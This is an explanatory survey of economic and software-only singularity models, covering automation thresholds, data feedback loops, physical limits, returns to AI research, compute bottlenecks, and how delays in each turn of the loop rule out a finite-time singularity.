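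In Korinek and Suh's baseline, capital stops having diminishing returns before full automation, once the share of tasks machines can do exceeds K/(K+L), where K is capital and L is labor. The threshold has this value because a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. People are scarce and wages are high until automation passes the threshold. After that, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so people do some of those tasks too and earn no more than a machine does. Output is then proportional to K + L, so each added unit of capital raises it by the same amount.

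But investment also raises the threshold. With three machines per worker it is 75%, and with 19 it is 95%. A burst of automation followed by a slowdown therefore removes the labour bottleneck only until the capital stock catches up. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of such a burst, wages collapse and then recover as labour becomes scarce again. They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society might reserve for people. If the rest of the economy can't make up for a shortage of this work, reserving these jobs would limit output just as a technical obstacle to automating them would.

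In the data model, when all tasks are alike, machines can do any of them, and prices set the boundary between human and machine tasks exactly at Korinek and Suh's threshold, with K × D^η in place of K. Data and investment together push the human share of tasks to zero at the singularity, so nobody has to choose a pace for automation.

This works only because Farboodi and colleagues assume that f, the efficiency with which machines use data, is above some positive minimum in every task. A machine can then learn any task from enough records. If f were zero for 5% of tasks, more records of those tasks would not help machines learn them, and the ceiling would return. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether such tasks exist, and historical data on automation can't settle the question because they cover only tasks that machines have already learned.

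Some evidence also suggests that real economies are less flexible than the symmetric data model. Its output is L + K × D^η, so labour and capital are perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, even if σ is close to zero. Most estimates of the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are below one. Real tasks probably differ a lot in how well machines can do them, so a change in prices shifts only a few tasks between workers and machines. This doesn't rule out a singularity, but it is a reason to expect more delay than the symmetric equations imply.

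### Nordhaus's singularity and its warning signs

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017, a draft of a paper published in 2021) shows how growth could become explosive without any tasks moving from people to machines. In its model, output comes from labour and "information capital", which improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, cheap information capital takes a growing share of production, and labour eventually stops being a constraint. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

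Nordhaus counts growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity, but output in his model stays finite at every date. Once capital dominates, its growth rate is proportional to its productivity, so the growth rate rises by 10% a year. This puts output on the double-exponential path from Ord's example. Output would become infinite in finite time only if capital improved faster as the economy grew, as it does when machines learn from production.

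In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow by 200% a year in year 80 because workers remain useful alongside ever better machines, whereas in the data model wages stagnate. Farboodi and colleagues also don't have to assume that labour and capital are good substitutes at the start, because automation makes them so.

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the United States was approaching a singularity and applied them to data that end between 2012 and 2015:

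| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one |
| Faster productivity growth | No, only 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Rising ratio of capital to output | No, a slow fall since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but slowly |
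| Unmeasured gains that show up outside information technology | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take even longer to reach 80% of all capital.

These tests are less informative about a data loop. Extending a trend in a straight line underestimates any self-reinforcing process. Capital's share of income can also be misleading, since it stays near 37% in Jones and Tonetti's middle case while growth accelerates. In the data model, a falling ratio of capital to output would even be a good sign, because better machines produce more output per unit of capital.

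Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* drops the capital–output test for a similar reason. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators, adds nine others and updates them every month. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". But capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets both count as strong evidence, meaning that each is higher than at least 95% of the values expected from its past behaviour. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use looks ordinary, though electricity generation has picked up slightly.

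### Land, energy and materials

Machines that can do all the work still need land, energy and minerals. To include them, let output be

Y = f × D^η × K^α

Here α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. The remaining 1−α belongs to inputs in fixed supply, whose constant amount is part of f. As before, K settles at s times D, which gives

dD/dt = f × s^α × D^(η+α)

The stock becomes infinite in finite time only if η + α is greater than one. The excess exponent is η + α − 1, and the date is

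T = 1/((η + α − 1) × g0)

The table shows what this means for η = 0.2 when both stocks initially grow at 3% a year.

| α | Excess exponent | Long-run outcome | Growth of the stocks after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Singularity after 167 years | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Singularity after 333 years | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 0 | Exponential growth | 3% |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | Growth slows towards zero | 2.3% |

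In a competitive economy, 1−α is the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed inputs. A singularity therefore requires the returns to data, η, to exceed that share. If owners of land and natural resources earned 10% of income, an η of 0.2 would be enough, but the 0.09 that Kim and colleagues' language models imply would not.

The condition is slightly stricter if data only makes machines better and doesn't make land more productive. The exponent is then α(1+η), which at η = 0.2 exceeds one only if α is above 0.83. With α at 0.9, the singularity arrives after 417 years instead of 333.

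Erdil and Besiroglu derive a similar condition for an economy that improves through research. They use an estimate from American data that implies a research return of about 0.32, which corresponds to η here. Growth then explodes if the elasticity of output with respect to all inputs that can accumulate is above 0.68, a threshold they consider low. A data loop with η = 0.2 needs an elasticity above 0.8, which leaves less room for scarce resources. Without learning or research, a fixed input always prevents explosive growth, and Korinek and Suh find that scarce minerals or other matter can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages.

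These formulas assume that capital and data can always make up for a shortage of land or energy. If these inputs are complements instead, energy becomes a weak link like labour, and growth can continue only while the energy needed per unit of output keeps falling. Nordhaus thinks this is possible in theory. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case. Melting a tonne of steel, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy that data cannot reduce.

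### How far away the physical limits are

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold even without any gains in efficiency.

Whether this is enough for a dramatic acceleration depends on how much the economy has to expand to speed up its growth. The next table again starts with both stocks growing at 3% a year.

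| η | α | Growth of the stocks once output is up 100-fold | Once output is up 1,000-fold | Rise in output needed for tenfold faster growth of the stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.6% | 5.6% | 100 billion-fold |
| 0.2 | 1 | 6.5% | 9.5% | 1 million-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11% | 22% | 3,200-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14% | 30% | 1,000-fold |

If η is 0.2 and energy use can grow at most a thousandfold, even an economy with no other fixed inputs would have to cut its energy use per unit of output to a thousandth of today's level to speed up tenfold. So the theorem's claim that any positive η is enough has little practical meaning when returns to data are weak.

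Strong returns to data and a fast start change this. If η is 0.2 and both stocks initially grow at 30% a year, output rises a thousandfold in about 11 years, by which time the stocks are growing at 95% a year. The same energy limit would stop this economy too, but only after an extraordinary boom.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a reason to expect such a start. If an AI system can do a worker's job, the economy can build more workers, and growth could reach 30% a year even without better technology. They estimate that computing power equivalent to one human brain costs about $15,000 a year. At that price, saving a fifth of output would be enough to reach 30% growth, and output would rise a hundredfold in about 18 years.

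They also note that economic growth has accelerated by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era before running into one major bottleneck, population growth. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold again. They think scarce inputs are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, and put the chance well below 40%. Overall, they consider the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century to be about even.

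The argument depends heavily on the cost estimate, which could easily be wrong. The estimate leaves out the robots needed to do people's physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, which is within the range of published estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. They expect those prices to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years.

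## Software-only singularity models

The loops described so far run through the whole economy. In a software-only loop, AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. In the models, software becomes infinitely good in finite time if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Estimates of whether it does fall on both sides of the line. If it does, the singularity could come within months or a few years of AI taking over the research. The main objection is that research also needs experiments, which need chips. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

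Researchers usually call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as any AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months, so the term also covers bursts that end long before anything becomes infinite.

### Deriving the condition

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability one unit of compute can run. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools that models use. If a company devotes C units of compute to running AI researchers, it has A × C of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a law of research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

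dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time often chase the same ideas, so λ is at most one. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth that a given research effort achieves by 29%. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent for training data in language models.)

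With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would fade. But AI researchers multiply as software improves, and replacing R with A × C gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The excess exponent is λ − β. Software therefore becomes infinite in finite time if λ exceeds β, and the date is

T = 1/((λ − β) × g0)

The condition for a singularity does not depend on the amount of compute. More chips raise the initial growth rate g0 and bring the singularity forward if the condition holds, but they can't produce one if it fails. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and software initially doubles every six months, the singularity comes after about seven years. If software initially doubles every month, it comes after about 14 months.

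Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), illustrate the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first researcher's two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling also takes 25% less time than the one before. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. If the number of papers triples each time instead, from two to six to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

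Eth and Davidson describe the returns to research with the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires r to be above one. In the example with papers, r is 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent on the stock, which here is 1 + λ − β. Both versions have a threshold of one, so the difference is easy to miss until someone calculates a date. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.05. Mistaking 1.2 for the exponent would make the predicted time to the singularity a quarter of the correct value. From here on, r means the ratio.

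### Evidence on the returns to software research

Under the law above, if research effort and software both grow at steady rates, software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort.

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field with good data. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for this field is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

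These figures count only savings in computing or data. Software progress also gives models new abilities, and techniques applied after the main training run add further gains. Eth and Davidson think each of these could double r, so they guess a value between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because chips became far more plentiful during the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have come from larger experiments rather than more research effort.

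Progress can be fast even in the lower part of that range. If software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the singularity comes in less than three months.

Newer estimates cover language models directly. Tadepalli cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of r, 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2). Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). That estimate compares growth in the efficiency of AI software, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Headcount is a crude measure of research because the companies also hired salespeople and managers, and the two growth rates come from different periods.

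### A simulation of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. At the start, 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher at a company, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays constant from then on. Research effort is the product of cognitive labour L and compute C, each raised to a power:

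R = L^α × C^(1−α)

This weakens the loop, because better software multiplies only L. The condition becomes αλ > β, and r becomes αλ/β.

To estimate r, they start from the 1.4 for image recognition, double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for techniques applied after training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy gains that came with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 to account for returns worsening before automation arrives. The result, 1.2, is close to the initial 1.4 only because large and uncertain corrections nearly cancel.

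Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at a ceiling, where progress stops. Davidson and Houlden draw each input at random from a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
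| Effect of parallel labour (αλ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is the exponent on cognitive labour. At 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 23%. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes from surveys of AI researchers and rough calculations, most of which gave multiples between 5 and 28.

The simulations give the following probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Packed into one year | Packed into four months |
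|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

"Years of progress" here means progress from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume each has contributed half, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvements. A version in which companies have to train each new generation of AI from scratch gives almost the same probabilities.

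These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress, with no acceleration afterwards, would be enough to produce four years of total progress in one year. If every input takes its median value, r drops below one after about a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. The pace peaks only about 17% above its starting level and then slows. Such a run makes three years of progress in about ten months, but hardly any of the speed comes from AI improving itself. Without the ceiling, the same values would lead to a singularity after about 11 months.

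The estimated limit on software efficiency is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, so matching the brain would make training roughly 10,000 times as efficient. They think software could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (each is a factor of ten), partly because people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on irrelevant things. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The largest gain they found in Epoch AI's records was two orders of magnitude over three years, in the efficiency of training models to the level of GPT-2. They admit that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork and don't put much faith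 in specific numbers.

### Would experiments hold back the researchers?

Davidson and Houlden's formula for research effort has an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and chips, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of chips. Critics doubt this because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a large number of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

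Davidson sets out this objection and responds to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A precise version of it uses the same kind of production function as the task models, with research labour L and compute C as the inputs:

Pace of progress = [½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research labour (L) and compute (C). Both inputs are scaled to equal one today. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With C fixed, the pace can't exceed ½^(1/ρ), no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

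| σ | ρ | Fastest possible pace, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used a σ of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

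Progress wouldn't stay at the cap either, because ideas keep getting harder to find and growth slows once extra researchers stop helping. If σ is below one and β is positive, there is no singularity, even if the cap is a thousand times today's pace. The cap still affects how far software gets before it slows, and it depends on the weights given to the two inputs as well as on σ. The formula arbitrarily weights them equally. If compute had a weight of 0.2, the cap at ρ = −0.4 would be 56 times today's pace instead of 6.

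Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, companies can also reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

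Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow, and the cap disappears. A sceptic can reply that the only experiments that count are those near the scale of the largest models, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't put a hard limit on progress. But the number of researchers rose quickly in the same period, which could have hidden a weaker limit.

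Finally, companies need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. They might extrapolate from small ones, or improve the tools around a model without retraining it. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, on fixed hardware, better software raises effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

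### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case. In the notation used here, they find:

| Elasticity σ between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | λ × (exponent on labour) > β |
| Below one | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

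They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers. The answer therefore depends mostly on σ, which they try to estimate from the choices of four AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are substitutes, companies should have responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on compute. If they are complements, the share going to wages should have risen.

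The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of the analysis, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute and there is no cap. In the second, the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, which have become more expensive as models have grown, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

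Neither result is solid. The first depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative lowers σ to 0.89, which would bring back a cap, though that estimate is only about one standard error below one. The second has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no data on most companies' research compute. They assume it always equals a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, and this fixes the number of frontier experiments. Once the analysis controls for training compute, only the number of employees varies, so the estimate is weak evidence of how useful extra experiments are. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

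Fixed compute could also matter because many new algorithms help only at a large scale. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. The researchers account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale. If only this remainder counted, r would be about 0.1, and a software-only loop would fizzle almost immediately.

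That reading is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found algorithms for large-scale training because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

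### How strong the loop is now

The models above start from full automation, but AI already helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in compute, staff or other outside inputs. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The acceleration sustains itself if

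(return to research) × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The first term is essentially r, with research inputs that include compute for experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set this term to one because algorithmic efficiency and these inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term from the historical relationship between training compute and scores, in which multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, as they assume, one more point requires about 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficiency.

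With a return of one, sustaining the rate of growth after a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. So if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, AI provides all the effort needed for the next gain. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

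No one has measured the actual gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear boost in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

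Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 9% gain in research productivity per point would more than triple productivity every year. The loop falls short only because efficiency must also rise quickly to keep the score climbing when compute is fixed.

The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and the survey concerned another model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, the current figure is already about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the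 move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If the highest estimate is right and research inputs only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the current estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than before, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

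Another estimate of the productivity gain comes from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, assuming the code is as good and concise as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

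More direct evidence on research by AI is mixed. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But when METR let AI agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model, the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply but stopped finding new ones much sooner than people did. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

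### An explosion before full automation

In Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, AI research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. These human tasks are like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. Better software lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks and get more done per unit of compute on the tasks they already do. An explosion requires both effects. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same compute has to cover more of them.

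A software-only singularity doesn't require full automation, because the share of tasks done by humans can shrink towards zero as software improves without bound. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this decline using the length of tasks that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. On METR's set of test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After excluding progress due to more compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the required value of one. The 1.07 mentioned earlier is the return for efficiency.

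When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from the range of published estimates, 49% of the draws lead to an explosion, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the main objection to a software-only singularity.

Even without that objection, the range for efficiency allows very different outcomes. Suppose automated research initially doubles efficiency every month and λ is 0.6. If the return is 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range, the singularity occurs after about four months. It occurs after about three years if the return is 1.07, and never if the return is below one.

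## What delays in the loop do to a singularity

The equations in the earlier sections reinvest every gain the moment it appears. In practice someone has to train the model, build the factory or finish the job that produces the data. Ord proves that if one turn of the loop always takes at least some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating but can't become infinite at a finite date. This matters most for software explosions that would supposedly last only months. An economy-wide loop that starts slowly would probably hit physical limits before construction delays changed its path much. Either loop could still speed up enormously without becoming infinite. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

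### Why a minimum turn time rules out infinity

The generation time is the time from one improvement to the next improvement that builds on it. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Suppose that every turn takes equally long, and let A_n be the capability of AI systems after n turns. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f is the gain from one turn. Each turn adds a finite amount, and only finitely many turns fit in before any given date. Capability is therefore finite at every date, however steeply f rises.

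For example, suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows by f(A) = A² per turn. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite at the end of the first turn. If the gain is instead added once at the end of each turn, capability is only 2 at that point, and the next four turns take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With a minimum turn time, every loop whose growth rate rises without limit grows faster than exponentially but never reaches a singularity. In continuous time, such growth is a narrow special case.

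How often gains compound barely matters at low growth rates, but a singularity requires gains to compound infinitely many times in a finite period.

### Ord's theorem

Turns might get shorter as AI improves, so Ord also lets each turn have its own length T_n. Write ΔA_n for the gain from turn n. A singularity occurs if and only if

ΣT_n is finite, and ΣΔA_n is infinite

The first condition means infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Ord calls it the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The second means the gains add up to more than any finite level.

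Turns that shrink towards zero aren't enough for a finite-time singularity. If turn n takes 1/n years, the first million turns take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit.

Large gains per turn of the loop can't produce a singularity if the turns shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, turn n takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows very fast but never reaches a singularity. In another, turn n takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in finite time.

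In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. In this loop, AI does the research that makes computers faster. When computers double in speed, the AI does its research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years.

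Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, because someone has to manufacture the new chips. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast, and their speed then quadruples every year. If the minimum is one month, they are 64 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows about 4,000-fold a year. Neither minimum allows a singularity, but most people would find the second case hard to tell from one.

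The doubling time can't replace the generation time in this test. The doubling time can fall towards zero just because each turn of the loop achieves more, even if every turn still takes three months.

### Delays when work overlaps

AI companies keep doing research while a model trains, but *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) shows that a delay in deploying ideas still removes the singularity. In the paper's model, research never stops, but an idea makes the AI workforce more productive only once a company has deployed it, a fixed time later. Over the length of one delay, the effective size of the workforce depends only on earlier ideas, so progress in that period is finite. The same holds for each period that follows, so progress never becomes infinite in finite time.

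They use an excess exponent of 0.39 and software that initially doubles every four and a half months. Without a delay, the singularity comes after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, it never comes, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Solving their equation numerically with the delay gives roughly a tenfold improvement after 17 months, 50-fold after two years and 5,000-fold after three.

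Discrete steps alone don't prevent a singularity. In the main model, improvements arrive one at a time and at random, but faster on average as capability rises. If each improvement doubles capability, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. The waits between improvements shrink towards zero, which satisfies the Zeno condition.

Some papers omit this point. For example, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) starts with an AI system that improves in steps, replaces the steps with a continuous equation and derives a latest possible date for the singularity. That date is correct for the equation, but it applies to the original steps only if the time each step takes shrinks fast enough. The paper also argues that limits on power, memory and bandwidth can prevent a singularity by themselves.

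Li and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't cover a loop with a second, instantaneous channel of feedback. The reduced data model has no such channel, and a delay in either half of its loop prevents a finite-time singularity. If new machines arrive two years after the investment, past output determines the capital stock for the next two years. Data can't become infinite in that time because its own exponent, η, is below one. If machines arrive at once but learn from data only after a delay, capital grows exponentially during the delay and also stays finite.

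Software might have the second channel. Companies can change a model's prompts and tools, or make it cheaper to run, without training a new one. If those changes alone gave increasing returns with no minimum delay, the singularity would return. Ord doubts it, because a fixed model that keeps redesigning the software around it would probably run out of improvements quickly.

### How long a turn takes

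Training a leading AI system took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Frontier models came one to two years apart because developers also needed time for research.

Learning from ordinary work can take much longer. Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that even a superintelligent system might enter the workforce like a brilliant graduate with no experience. Reaching senior-level competence could take it from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A chief executive learns partly by living through a business cycle. Many copies could pool their experience, and simulations could help, but the copies can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. In the data model, more machines always mean more data, but adding machines doesn't reveal the outcome of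 a five-year project any sooner.

The effect of these delays depends on growth per turn, which is the growth rate multiplied by the length of a turn. The smooth formula is a fair guide until growth per turn gets close to 100%. For each step, the table shows when that would happen if that step alone set the length of a turn. The construction times are assumed round numbers.

| Step | Time it takes | Growth rate at which the smooth formula fails | Basis for the time |
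|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the software around a model | Seconds | Too high to matter | Ord |
| Training a leading model | 3 months | 400% a year | Forethought |
| Developing the next frontier model | 1–2 years | 50–100% a year | Forethought |
| Building a data centre | 2 years | 50% a year | Assumption |
| Building a chip factory | 4 years | 25% a year | Assumption |
| Learning a senior job | 6 months to 20 years | 5–200% a year | Ord, interviewed by Wiblin |
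| Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips | Decades | 5% a year or less | Ord |

A slow step holds back the whole loop only if every gain has to pass through it before producing the next one. For example, an economy can keep building data centres with today's chips while engineers spend decades developing a new way to print chips.

### What delays do to each loop

If each turn takes two years in the data economy with η = 0.2 and stocks that initially grow at 3% a year, growth reaches 50% a year after about 173 years. On the smooth path it takes 157 years, so the formula is only about 10% off until then.

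The two paths soon separate. The smooth path becomes infinite in ten years, or 1/φ turns. With two-year turns, the stocks grow 76-fold in that time, and their growth rate reaches about 84% a year. If turns took three months, the same growth would take 15 months, and the stocks would then be growing 130-fold a year.

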